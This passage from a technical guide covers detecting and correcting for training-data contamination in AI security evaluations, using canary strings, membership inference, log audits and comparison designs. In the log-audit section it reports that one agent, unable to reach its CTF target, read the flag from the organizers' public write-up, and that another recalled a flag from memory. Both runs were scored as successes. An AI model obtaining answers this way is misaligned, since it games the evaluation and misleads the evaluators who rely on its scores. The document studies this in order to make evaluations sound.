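The attempts must also be independent. A hundred functions from one file would be closer to one attempt than to a hundred, because a model that trained on one of them probably trained on them all. A random sample from the whole application may include very few functions from the invoice-import module, which was public for three weeks in 2024 and is the part most likely to have leaked. The evaluator should therefore test that module separately. If the model failed all thirty attempts there, that would put the module's reproducible share below about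 10%.

These limits apply only to text that the model would reproduce when asked in this way, not to knowledge that it can use but can't recite. For example, a model might have learned from a release note that this product has had trouble with credit notes, yet be unable to reproduce any of the release note's text. Completion tests also miss what a model learned from semantic duplicates, which may share no text with the target. A long series of failed completions therefore can't establish that the target was held out.

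The evaluator can run the same test on the public descriptions of the 12 flaws. If the model completes the customer notice about the invoice export almost word for word, including an odd phrase that appears in no other notice, it must have trained on the notice or a copy of it. The evaluator then marks that flaw as already known to the model, whatever the tests of the code show.

### Canary strings

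Canary strings, such as the one in EVMbench's files, mainly help developers exclude files from training data. They are usually long and random, so an evaluator can also give the model the first half of one and ask for the rest. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing the last 16 is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 quintillion, so a correct answer is nearly conclusive evidence that the string was in the training data.

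If a model can reproduce a file's canary string, the string was probably in its training data, but this is weaker evidence that the file was. People quote the canary strings of well-known benchmarks in papers, code and forum posts, so the model could have learned the string from one of those. To avoid this, the author can put a different string in each file and never mention it anywhere else.

A model's failure to complete the string is weak evidence that the file was absent from its training data. Models often fail to memorize a random string that appears there only once or twice. Someone may also have deleted the string before the file entered the corpus, and a paraphrase or short extract of the file would normally lack it.

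If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the evaluator can test for weaker memorization. The evaluator generates 999 decoys with the same random process that produced the real string, keeps them private, and measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings. If the real string was not in the training data, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

An author can't add a canary to copies that have already leaked. The invoicing company planted none before the contractor's public fork in 2024, but code often contains accidental ones, such as a random identifier in a test file. The evaluator could use one from the import module after checking that it isn't a working password or key. The company can also prepare for future evaluations by putting a different canary in each copy it gives to a tester or contractor. If a later model completes one, the company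 will know which copy leaked.

### Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it, and training tends to raise these probabilities for the texts it includes. The simplest method computes the average loss of a text *x* with *n* tokens:

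L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means that the text was predictable to the model, which may be a sign that the model was trained on it. But ordinary code is predictable even to a model that was not trained on it. MinK%Prob is meant to solve this by looking only at the least probable tokens, because boilerplate reveals little. PAC instead compares the file with slightly altered versions, which should be about as easy to predict but were probably not in the training data.

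Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, describe a competition to find better methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given source code file. The organizers needed models with public training data so that they would know the right answers. They gave participants two versions of StarCoder2 and kept a third model, Mellum-4B, for the final evaluation. The files known to be in the training data came from a subset of The Stack v2. The other files came from The Heap, a dataset whose creators had removed exact and near copies of anything in The Stack v2.

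Two groups of files can differ in ways unrelated to training. If one group is newer, for example, a method could score well just by detecting the names of recent libraries. The organizers therefore trained a simple classifier using only which words occurred in each file, and kept only the files it misclassified.

They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training file above a random file from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. The winning method, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on the smaller StarCoder2 model and 0.753 on Mellum. The other four methods, including the three described above, scored between 0.563 and 0.613. One of these, CalibratedProbs, scored 0.66 in its developers' own tests but 0.591 in the final evaluation.

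SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to the parts of a file that reflect its author's habits, such as comments, long names and "TODO" notes. It also uses the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model whose weights are private.

Some of SERSEM's lead may come from how the organizers filtered the dataset. If they kept only the files that the word classifier got wrong, the filter reversed the pattern of words without removing it. SERSEM appears to learn from labelled files, so it could pick up the reversed pattern, while a method based only on loss could not.

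Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, propose a method for testing models whose weights are private but whose providers return token probabilities, as OpenAI and Google do through some of their interfaces. The researchers fine-tune a second model, called a shadow model, on half of a benchmark. They then train a classifier to distinguish the shadow model's answers on that half from its answers on the rest. The classifier uses how closely the generated code resembles the reference solution, how predictable the code is and whether it passes the tests. Finally, they apply the classifier to the answers of the model under test.

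They tried the method on StarCoder-7B, and it identified over 65% of the 108 items from APPS, a programming benchmark, that Zhou and colleagues had found in the model's training data. This figure means little without the false alarm rate, because a method that flagged two thirds of all items at random would do as well. The researchers do report that the method was more precise than earlier ones in their main experiments, which used models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

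For a security evaluation, the method has two drawbacks. It treats a correct answer as a sign of leakage, so it could flag a skilled model that had never seen the answers. Fine-tuning also exposes the shadow model to the test items at the end of training, when they probably leave a stronger trace than a file that appeared once among billions of others in a large model's training data.

### How likely a flagged file is to have been in the training data

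Suppose the invoicing application has 2,000 first-party files and 5% of them were in the training data. The evaluator uses a membership test that detects 20% of training files and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 20 of the 100 training files and 19 of the 1,900 others. The probability that a flagged file was in the training data is therefore:

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51%

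A file the test doesn't flag has a 4.1% chance of having been in the training data, down from 5%. The evaluator learns little about a single file from either result.

The probability that a flagged file was in the training data depends heavily on the probability before the test. If a file from a popular library starts at 50%, a flag from the same test would raise its probability to 95%. A file that starts at 0.5% would rise to only 9%. The test is therefore least informative for code that has probably stayed private, which is the code an evaluator most wants to check.

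A detection rate of 20% may also be optimistic. Katzy and colleagues chose the AUC partly because researchers disagree about what false-alarm rate is acceptable. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.773 corresponds to detecting about 10% of training files at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to detecting about 2.5%. These detection rates would lower the 51% in the invoicing example to about 35% and 11%, respectively.

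The total number of flags can be more informative than any single flag. If none of the 2,000 files had been in the training data, the evaluator would expect about 20 false alarms, give or take four or five. A total of 39 flags would be strong evidence that at least some of the files were in the training data, though the evaluator couldn't tell which.

This reasoning works only if the false-alarm rate is 1% for this company's code and the errors are roughly independent. The evaluator can estimate the rate from files the company's developers wrote after the model's training ended. But newer files may use different libraries or conventions, the same problem the competition organizers faced.

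### Reading the log of a run

An evaluator can check the log of a run for signs that the model used knowledge it could not have obtained during the run. For each important detail the agent mentions, such as a path, an error message or a flag, the evaluator finds where it first appears in the log. If it first appears in the agent's own text rather than in a prompt or tool output, the agent must have guessed it, worked it out or remembered it.

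*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to CTF challenges. Its tool, CTF-Abacus, puts everything an agent did in chronological order and finds whether the flag first appeared in output from the target, in an outside source or in the model's reasoning. A language model identifies the first real attack on the target. The tool counts the run as a genuine solution if the attack came first and the target then revealed the flag.

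The researchers ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The models recovered 1,056 flags. An observed attack preceded 72.9% of them, and for another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither an observed attack nor confirmed reasoning to explain them.

Prior familiarity explained very few of those 171 cases. In 151 of them, the target exposed the flag without any demonstrated attack, for example because a file contained it in plain text. Seventeen flags came from memory or from looking up a solution. Reviewers classified nine of these as recalled, which leaves eight that were looked up.

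In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program to solve a challenge, but the download failed and the local files were empty. It then wrote that the challenge was well known and gave the correct flag. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organizers' public repository and read the flag in a write-up. Both runs counted as successes under ordinary scoring, but only the first involved knowledge from training.

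Nine recalled flags out of 1,056 is less than 1%, which is surprisingly low for public challenges. But this kind of audit can detect only blatant recall. An agent that remembers a write-up and follows its steps against the target will appear to have solved the challenge without prior knowledge. Many providers also hide or summarize their models' reasoning, so an evaluator may never see a remark that reveals recall.

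The audit is fairly reliable. Security researchers who re-examined 92 runs without seeing the tool's verdicts agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of its verdicts that no attack was demonstrated. A simpler check, based on keywords in the command that produced the flag, failed to distinguish the two groups, marking 28.2% of the solutions with an observed attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones.

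*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure for recall, a solution-leakage rate of about 14% for a frontier model on InterCode-CTF, a benchmark made from 100 picoCTF tasks. It credits the figure to Peng and colleagues, but they ran their own experiments on a different set of challenges that they had selected to minimize contamination. The 14% is therefore probably not their own measurement, and an evaluator should trace the original experiment and its definition of leakage before relying on it.

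The 14% leakage rate also looks high compared with the audit by Milner and colleagues, which included InterCode-CTF. The six models in the audit typically recovered 79% of that benchmark's flags, or roughly 470 in total if the audit covered all 100 tasks. At a 14% leakage rate, about 66 of those solutions would be leaked, but the audit found nine recalled flags across all four of its benchmarks. The two figures may measure different things, since a leakage rate could include solutions that the model looked up, or remembered and then carried out.

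In the invoicing example, suppose the agent writes that an invoice with a negative quantity causes the error "BAL-207 ledger mismatch" before it has opened the billing code or triggered the error. The message appears in one of the public support threads and nobody could plausibly guess it, so this is good evidence that the agent used what it had learned from that thread.

Other behaviour is harder to interpret. For example, the agent may begin by opening the file behind /credit-notes/apply, an endpoint mentioned in a release note. It may remember the note, or it may have reasoned that code which changes a customer's balance is a sensible place to start. If it starts there on every run but shows no similar preference in an unfamiliar application with a credit-note feature, memory is the more likely explanation.

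## Estimating how far prior exposure raised the score

A log may show that a model found a flaw in the invoicing application by using something it had read in training, such as an error message from a public support thread. The evaluator doesn't know whether the model would have found that flaw anyway, or how many of the other flaws it found also depended on what it had learned in training. Only the developer could find out for certain, by retraining the model without the material about the application and comparing the two scores, and for a large model this would cost far too much.

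Researchers compare a model's results on software it has probably seen in training with its results on software it probably hasn't. The two sets always differ in other ways too, such as how hard their flaws are to find, so training data may not explain the whole gap.

### Open-source and closed-source code

In the comparison closest to the invoicing case, Dozono and colleagues tested five models on their 35 flaws from the closed-source product Teamscale and on 100 flaws from CWE-Bench-Java, a public benchmark in which each flaw has a CVE record and comes from a different open-source Java project. For each flaw, the models received the files that the eventual fix had changed and had to name the methods (functions in a Java program) that needed repair. A report counted as finding the flaw if it named at least one of the methods the fix had modified, and as a false alarm if it named none of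 them.

Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the flaws that it finds. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Precision, open / closed | Recall, open / closed | F1, open / closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% / 22% | 75% / 40% | 57% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% / 26% | 74% / 57% | 51% / 35% |
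| GPT-4o | 67% / 45% | 76% / 57% | 71% / 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% / 43% | 42% / 26% | 51% / 32% |
| o3-mini | 62% / 36% | 68% / 46% | 65% / 40% |

Every model did worse on the closed code by all three measures. On average, precision fell from 56% to 34%, recall fell from 67% to 45%, and F1 fell by about 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the models, and the drop in F1 was significant for three. None of Gemini 1.5 Pro's drops was significant.

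Dozono and colleagues call this strong evidence that contamination inflates scores. It is good evidence of a gap, but the cause is less certain. Access-control flaws make up 71% of the Teamscale set and 46% of the open-source set. That difference alone doesn't explain the gap, because the models found access-control flaws slightly more often than injection flaws in the open-source set. With Teamscale's mix of flaws, the open-source set's average recall would be about 70% instead of 67%.

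A bigger problem is that the access-control group probably contains different kinds of flaws in the two datasets. All 46 open-source flaws in the group are path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. A model can often spot path traversal in the few lines that build the path. The study doesn't break down Teamscale's access-control flaws any further, but in a commercial product many of them are probably missing permission checks. To notice a missing check, a model has to work out who is supposed to have access. Average F1 fell most in this category, by 27 points, compared with 16 points for injection flaws. GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale's injection flaws than on the open-source ones, though Teamscale has only ten.

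The closed-source flaws also all come from a single product, Teamscale, which has a fairly uniform coding style. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier, for example because its flaws are unusually complex. Their significance test can't rule this out, because it treats the 35 flaws as independent, and anything unusual about Teamscale would affect them all.

Newer models have replaced all five models in the study. A stronger model can find more flaws by analysis and so may depend less on memory, but it may also have memorized more. Subtracting 20 points from a current model's score on public code is therefore not a reliable way to estimate its score on the invoicing application.

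### Before and after the training cutoff

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on flaws disclosed before its training cutoff with its scores on flaws disclosed after it. Both groups can come from the same benchmark, which keeps the task, programming language and scoring method the same. Dozono and colleagues tried this with their open-source set, which has 81 flaws with CVE records from before 2023 and 19 with later records.

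| Model | Training cutoff | F1, CVEs before 2023 | F1, CVEs from 2023 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 74% | 56% |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 70% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 52% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 59% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 52% | 46% |

Every model had a lower F1 on the later flaws, by 13 points on average. The researchers tested 15 differences (three measures for each of five models), but only three were statistically significant: o3-mini's F1 and recall, and GPT-4o's recall. They call the result inconclusive.

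The flaws' dates further weaken the evidence that prior exposure raised the scores. The researchers describe the later group as mostly postdating the models' cutoffs, but they split the flaws at the start of 2023, and the earliest cutoff is in October of that year. Only one of the 19 later flaws has a CVE record from 2024, so at least 18 predate the cutoffs of both Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 was still 11 points lower on the later group. Those flaws may be harder, or there may have been less public discussion of them when Anthropic collected its data. GPT-4o and o3-mini have the earliest cutoffs and the largest drops, which is consistent with contamination, but Gemini's cutoff is only a month later and its F1 dropped by just five points.

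Even a split at the right date wouldn't separate seen code from unseen code, because the faulty code may have been public for years before anyone disclosed the flaw. Dozono and colleagues add that programmers have written much recent code with AI assistants, so it may resemble what the models learned from. Both effects make the later flaws more familiar to a model and shrink the gap between its scores on earlier and later flaws. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the model gained little from exposure.

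Models sometimes score higher on test items that postdate their training cutoff than on the test as a whole. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) asked models whether individual Java methods were vulnerable. For each model, they labelled a test item "risky" if its CVE predated the model's cutoff and "clean" if it didn't. If memorization had inflated the scores, the models should have done worse on the clean items than on the whole test. Of eight large models, six did better on the clean items, one did equally well and one did worse. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 48.8% on the whole test to 52.8% on the clean items, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 44.4% to 48.0%. Szolnoki and Antal write that their four strongest models all improved, but in their figures one of them, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 30.2% to 28.6%.

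Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the risky items happen to be harder. The comparison is also crude, because the whole test includes the clean items, which make up about 88% of it for GPT-4o. To save money, the researchers tested each of these models on only 200 methods. If 17% of those were vulnerable, as in the full dataset, that is about 34 methods, so a few different answers could have produced changes of this size.

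*PentestEval* shows how much the content of the two groups matters. The benchmark divides a penetration test into stages and scores nine models on each. *PentestEval* sorts its 291 weaknesses by each model's cutoff and concludes that the models had no consistent or substantial advantage on the earlier ones. But that conclusion combines stages with opposite patterns. All nine models did better on the earlier group when proposing searches for weaknesses in the target, by 10 to 30 points in overlap with the experts' list. All nine did worse on the earlier group when writing exploits, and their rate of working exploits was 49 points lower on average.

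Neither pattern is good evidence about contamination, because the later group also contains 83 weaknesses that are undisclosed or have no CVE record, such as weak passwords. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 13 of the 96 weaknesses in the later group are CVEs disclosed after its cutoff. A search of public databases can't find a weakness that no database lists, and a weak password may be much easier to exploit than a complicated software flaw. Models with no memory of any CVE could therefore show both patterns.

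Many benchmarks also have too few flaws from after the cutoff for a reliable estimate. In *CyberGym*, an agent built on GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of 1,365 earlier flaws and 5.6% of 142 later ones. If exposure caused the whole difference, it would account for about two fifths of the agent's success rate on the earlier flaws. But 5.6% is only eight flaws, and if the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 flaws from before the cutoff with 15 from after it. GPT-4o repaired one more of the later flaws than of the earlier ones, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired one more of the earlier flaws.

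Testing more agents on the same few flaws doesn't solve this problem. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), splitting the results at the training cutoff left 16 later results in each setting, but they came from only three CVEs. If those three were unusually hard, all 16 results would be misleading.

When a model's scores on samples from before and after its training cutoff really do match, there can also be more than one explanation. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested models on 834 code samples from the Linux kernel and found no measurable advantage from contamination. The models made the same systematic errors on samples from before and after their cutoffs, and Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that they lacked the necessary security reasoning. The result may not hold for more capable models, because a model that does a task badly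 may be unable to use what it has seen.

*BenchChecker* (2026) looks for signs that a repository was in a model's training data, rather than relying on dates alone, and uses code similarity to pick out the test items the model has most likely seen. On two benchmarks of ordinary bug fixes, closed-source models scored significantly lower without those items. This drop is evidence of contamination, but code that closely resembles other public code may also be easier to repair.

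### Old challenges and live competitions

Organizers of CTF competitions normally keep new challenges secret until the event begins, so a model can't have trained on the solutions. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025, pairing each of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with each of two agent programs. They also ran the six pairings on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which collects competition challenges from 2017 to 2023. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt.

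On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, which works out to about 26 of 180 and 11 of 176. All six combinations did better on the old challenges, and the three models ranked in the same order on both sets. Prior exposure is very plausible, because all three models had training-data cutoffs after 2023 and many of the old challenges have public write-ups.

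The live challenges may also have been harder. The researchers compared the competitions using weights from CTFtime, a site that tracks such events and bases the weights on participation, past results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6. The researchers consider these averages broadly comparable, but the difference suggests that the live events were harder. The weights also apply to whole competitions, and a highly rated competition can include easy challenges.

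One of the live events, SekaiCTF, was clearly very hard for these agents, and only one of the six combinations earned a rank there. But leaving out its 37 challenges would raise the live average only to about 8%, even if the agents solved none of them. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate difficulty from contamination, and they call their results indicative.

They also tried to suppress prior knowledge directly by rerunning one of the agent programs on the old challenges with an added instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge". The number of solved challenges fell from 26 to 17 with GPT-4.1 and from 23 to 18 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined success rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). The researchers attribute much of this fall to contamination.

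That is hard to establish from an instruction. A model can't forget a write-up on request, and it may be unable to identify which of its ideas came from one. If it follows the instruction literally, it may also avoid using legitimate knowledge, such as how a common encryption mistake works, and so do worse on challenges it has never seen. The instruction was also meant to stop agents from looking up solutions, so some of the fall could come from less retrieval. The fall could also be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of 360 results as independent, a fall of this size would occur about one time in ten with no real effect.

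Lee and colleagues do not report giving the agents the same instruction on live challenges, which would have been a useful control. The agents have no solutions to remember there, so any drop in score would measure the harm done by the instruction itself. Subtracting that drop from the one on old challenges would give a better estimate of the effect of memory.

In their separate experiment, a web-search tool nearly doubled the success rate on old challenges. That increase measures runtime retrieval, so it shouldn't be added to either of these gaps.

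### Leaking test items on purpose

Researchers who train a model themselves can decide which test items it sees. *Chasing Shadows* fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, to recognize vulnerable functions in three public datasets. It trained one model per dataset without any of the test functions, then five more with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of the test set added to the training data.

Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it almost in proportion. If the model improved only on the leaked functions, its F1 on them must have risen by roughly 0.40 to 0.55. F1 doesn't average exactly this way, but the pattern suggests that the model mostly memorized the leaked answers. The leaked functions enlarged the training set by only about 7%, so the extra training data probably explains little of the gain apart from memorization.

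This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of two different sets of software, but the size of the effect is specific to the experiment. The model's training ended with ten passes over the data, and every leaked function came with the correct answer. A release note about the invoicing application would be far rarer in a model's training data and might never mention a vulnerability. The researchers describe the effects in their experiments as "illustrative lower bounds", but ordinary web exposure could have a much smaller effect.

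When introducing this experiment, the researchers say leakage occurs in 57% of the papers they reviewed, but their detailed count is 47 out of 72, or 65%. They found explicit evidence of leakage in 20 papers (28% of the 72). In the other 27, leakage was only likely, for example because the test data was public before the model's cutoff. None of these figures measures how much leakage changed the papers' results.

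*LeakScale* (2026) uses a more careful design. The researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite halves of a benchmark, so each copy served as the unexposed comparison on the half it had not seen. Because the tasks depended on private facts that a model couldn't work out, general ability couldn't explain a gain. Exposure raised scores for both model families in both programming domains tested, and the gains persisted when the researchers reworded or restructured the tasks. This agrees with the gains of about ten points from rewritten murder mysteries. The researchers note that their results apply to controlled training after the main training phase, not to natural contamination from the web.

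Fine-tuning can also change scores on items that nobody leaked. In *CleanScore* (2026), accuracy on a private control set rose by 6.7 points after the researchers leaked problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Without the control set, they would have attributed that improvement to the leak. In another experiment, on science questions, the leaked items were supposed to gain at least five points relative to the others but lost 22. Experimenters should therefore confirm that a leak worked before using it to judge a method of detecting contamination.

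### Described and undescribed flaws in the invoicing application

The evaluator of the invoicing application can't retrain a commercial model, but can compare how often it finds the 12 flaws that have public descriptions with how often it finds the 28 that don't. Suppose a new model finds 10 of the 12 described flaws (83%) and 15 of the 28 undescribed ones (54%), a gap of about 30 points.

Some of that gap may exist because the described flaws are easier. For example, customers ran into two of them by accident. *Excess Separability* (2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks in general, since easy items tend to be short, conventional and more likely to recur online.

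The evaluator can estimate how much easier the described flaws are to find by running an older model whose training ended before any of the 12 descriptions appeared. Suppose this model finds 5 of the described flaws and 8 of the others.

| | 12 described flaws | 28 undescribed flaws | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10 (83%) | 15 (54%) | 30 points |
| Older model | 5 (42%) | 8 (29%) | 13 points |
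| Improvement | 42 points | 25 points | 17 points |

The older model can't have learned from the descriptions, so its gap of 13 points should reflect only how easy the flaws are. Subtracting it from the new model's gap gives what statisticians call a difference in differences:

(10/12 − 15/28) − (5/12 − 8/28) ≈ 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17

On the undescribed flaws, the new model improved on the older one by 25 percentage points. The same improvement on the described flaws would have raised the number found from 5 to 8, but the new model found 10. The descriptions therefore helped it find an estimated two extra flaws. Without them, it would have found 23 of the 40 flaws instead of 25, and scored 57.5% instead of 62.5%.

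### What the calculation assumes

The main assumption is that, without the descriptions, the new model would have improved by the same number of points on both groups. This could easily be wrong, because developers may have given the new model extra practice with common flaws such as missing permission checks. If those flaws are more common in the described group, the new model would improve more on that group even without remembering anything about the application. The evaluator should compare the types of flaw in the two groups before trusting the result.

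The older model's training data must also exclude the descriptions. Advisories about libraries are often years old, so the evaluator has to compare the date of each description with the older model's training cutoff. If the older model had learned from some of the descriptions, its own gap would be too large and the estimate too small.

The calculation also treats the 28 undescribed flaws as unaffected by exposure, but six of them involve code that the inventory traced to a public source. The descriptions may have helped the new model find other flaws in the same application. In either case, exposure would raise the new model's score on the 28 flaws too, and the calculation would underestimate the effect.

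Both models need the same agent software, budget and number of attempts, and neither should have web access. The evaluator should also choose the groups before seeing any results, which the dated list of 12 descriptions makes possible. In one analysis, *CleanScore* examined only the 25 leaked problems that its model had newly learned to solve. Accuracy on fresh versions of those problems rose by 40 points, but this was only 15 points more than in a suitable control, and the difference was not statistically significant.

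A single older model is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. *ConStat* (2024) uses a group of reference models. To apply its method to the invoicing application, the evaluator would rank the new model among the reference models by their scores on the undescribed flaws. The evaluator would then find the score that a model of the same rank achieves on the described flaws, and attribute anything above it to contamination. This doesn't assume that models improve by the same number of points on both sets of flaws.

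Suitable reference models are hard to find because any model that predates the descriptions is probably weaker than the new one. Its score therefore can't show how such a capable model would do on the 12 flaws without having seen the descriptions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar problem with public benchmarks. In one set of results for 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. The estimated effect was stable only with a benchmark for which the clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

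### Why 40 flaws are too few

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate of 17 points is very uncertain. Each of the four success rates has a sampling error that depends on the rate *p* and the number of flaws *n*. The standard error of the difference in differences combines all four:

SE = √(Σ p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 0.22

A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from −26 to +60 points. The results are therefore compatible with a large benefit from the descriptions, no benefit, or a disadvantage. Without the descriptions, the new model might have found anywhere from about 18 to 27 of the 40 flaws.

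This formula treats the two models' results as independent, although both attempted the same flaws. If the new model found every flaw that the older one found, an interval based on the change for each flaw would be narrower, from about −16 to +49, but would still include zero.

By the rule used in the leaderboard study, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. With 40 flaws, that is 61 points. Detecting a 17-point effect would take about 540 flaws, if the success rates and the proportion of described flaws stayed the same. Few applications have that many confirmed flaws. Running each model ten times would reduce the effect of variation between runs, but there would still be only 12 described flaws.

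The evaluator can also give the older model the 12 descriptions in its prompt. If that model then finds 9 of the described flaws instead of 5, the full text helped it find four more, and a partial memory of the text would probably have helped less. Four is only a rough estimate of the most the new model could have gained from prior exposure, because the new model might make better use of a description but would also need the help less often.

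## Choosing a target and stating what the result shows

The evaluator of the invoicing application has only 40 flaws to work with, which is too few to measure precisely how much prior exposure raised the score. The choice of target and the wording of the result therefore matter more than any later correction to the score. Both depend on how much prior knowledge the evaluator accepts as legitimate.

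### Whether knowing the libraries invalidates a result

Four fifths of the invoicing application's code comes from public libraries, and the model has probably trained on most of them. Evaluators disagree about whether that spoils the test.

On the strict view, a model discovers a flaw only if the flawed code was absent from its training data. A model trained on a library's source, its documentation and years of discussion about its faults doesn't have to work out how the library behaves. Its score on the invoicing application would poorly predict its performance on, say, an industrial controller whose manufacturer wrote all the software. A strict evaluator would exclude every flaw that involves a library, and might reject the application as a target.

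On the permissive view, real attackers know public libraries too, so a test that excludes them is artificial. Nearly all commercial applications contain open-source code, and professional testers are expected to know its weak points. *PentestEval* tests this knowledge in one stage, where the model has to list publicly known weaknesses that might affect the target.

Some researchers accept that a model was trained on the target's code and argue only about whether it had also learned the answer. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) concedes that the training data for its two DeepSeek models probably included the source code of the tested programs, and possibly the published inputs that crash them. It argues that the agent constructed its own inputs, because they often differed in length from the published ones. This is weak evidence, since a model that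 had learned how a flaw works during training could write a new input of any length.

Most of the disagreement disappears once the evaluator states which claim the result is meant to support. Prior knowledge is legitimate if the model would also have it in the other cases the claim covers. A model that knows a popular library can use that knowledge on thousands of applications, but remembering a support thread about the invoicing application helps it only with that application.

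If the claim is that the model discovers unknown flaws, its training data may include the libraries but must not include the flaws. The evaluator should therefore exclude the three library flaws that have advisories and the nine other flaws with public descriptions. The five flaws that come from using a sound library unsafely can stay if nobody has described them and the report states that the libraries were in the training data. If the claim extends to software built from components outside the training data, the evaluator must exclude these five as well.

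If the claim is about the practical risk to this application, all of the model's knowledge counts, because an attacker who uses the model benefits from its memory of the release notes as well as its skill. The attacker can also search the web, so a test without web access could understate the risk. Supplying the source code could overstate it, because most attackers wouldn't have the code.

When models have different training cutoffs, the newer one may have read advisories that didn't exist when the older one was trained. A buyer who wants the better tool today can treat that as an ordinary advantage, but someone who wants to know which model analyses code better should count only the flaws that neither could have read about. In the invoicing example, the new model beats the older one by 25 flaws to 13 overall and by 15 to 8 on the 28 undescribed flaws, so its lead falls from 30 percentage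 points to 25.

### Safety thresholds and product claims

Some AI developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. If prior exposure inflates a score, the developer may add safeguards that the model doesn't need. If the evaluator mistakes real skill for memory, the developer may release a dangerous model without the stronger safeguards. The second mistake is usually worse, so the evaluator should compare the threshold with the score without any correction for prior exposure. For the invoicing application, that score is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 76%. If the threshold were 70%, this result would not show that the model was below it.

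Prior exposure to a target can make a low score more reassuring. If the model had read descriptions of 12 of the target's 40 flaws and still found very few of the 40, it would probably do no better on unfamiliar software. This holds only if the agent had good tools and a sufficient budget, since a badly equipped agent can fail even if the model is capable.

For a company that sells the model as a security scanner, overstating the model's ability is the more harmful error, because customers may skip other checks. The company should therefore rely on the flaws least affected by exposure. Suppose the new model found 11 of the 22 flaws with no known public source and 4 of the 6 undescribed flaws in code that the inventory traced to public sources. The first group alone gives a rate of 50%, with an interval of about 31% to 69%, so the company could not responsibly advertise that its scanner finds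 60% of unknown flaws.

Both intervals treat the flaws as a random sample from similar software. They don't reflect how much other applications differ from this one, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### The choices of target

Every kind of target leaves some exposure. The table compares six of them.

| Target | Exposure that remains | Cost | Realism | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private application | Libraries, common patterns and unrecorded leaks | High, because experts must find and confirm the flaws | High | Poor for outsiders, who can't get the code |
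| Flaws published after the cutoff | The faulty code, which may have been public for years | Low | High | Good, but only for models with older cutoffs |
| Purpose-built software | Templates, libraries and copied types of flaw | High if experts write it | Often limited | Good while the answers stay private |
| Live competition | Familiar techniques and types of puzzle | Low, but the organizers fix the date | Limited | Poor, because contestants publish solutions |
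| Real system with no planted flaws | Public code and earlier flaws | Very high | Very high | Limited, because the system changes |
| Flaws moved into other code | The original flaw, its fix and descriptions of both | Moderate | Fairly high | Good until training data includes the new versions |

Flaws published after a model's training cutoff take the least work to use as targets, because public records supply both the flaw and the fix. Shi and colleagues point out that this only delays contamination, since the next model will have a later cutoff. They make the same objection to live competitions. A live challenge is nonetheless new on the day of the competition, which may be one reason the agents in CTFusion solved a smaller share of live challenges than of old ones.

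Software built for an evaluation may still be familiar to the model being tested. *PentestEval* reconstructs attacks from public incident reports and extends Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable environments. It also includes an undisclosed flaw, but most of the listed weaknesses are known CVEs in popular frameworks such as Struts and Jenkins.

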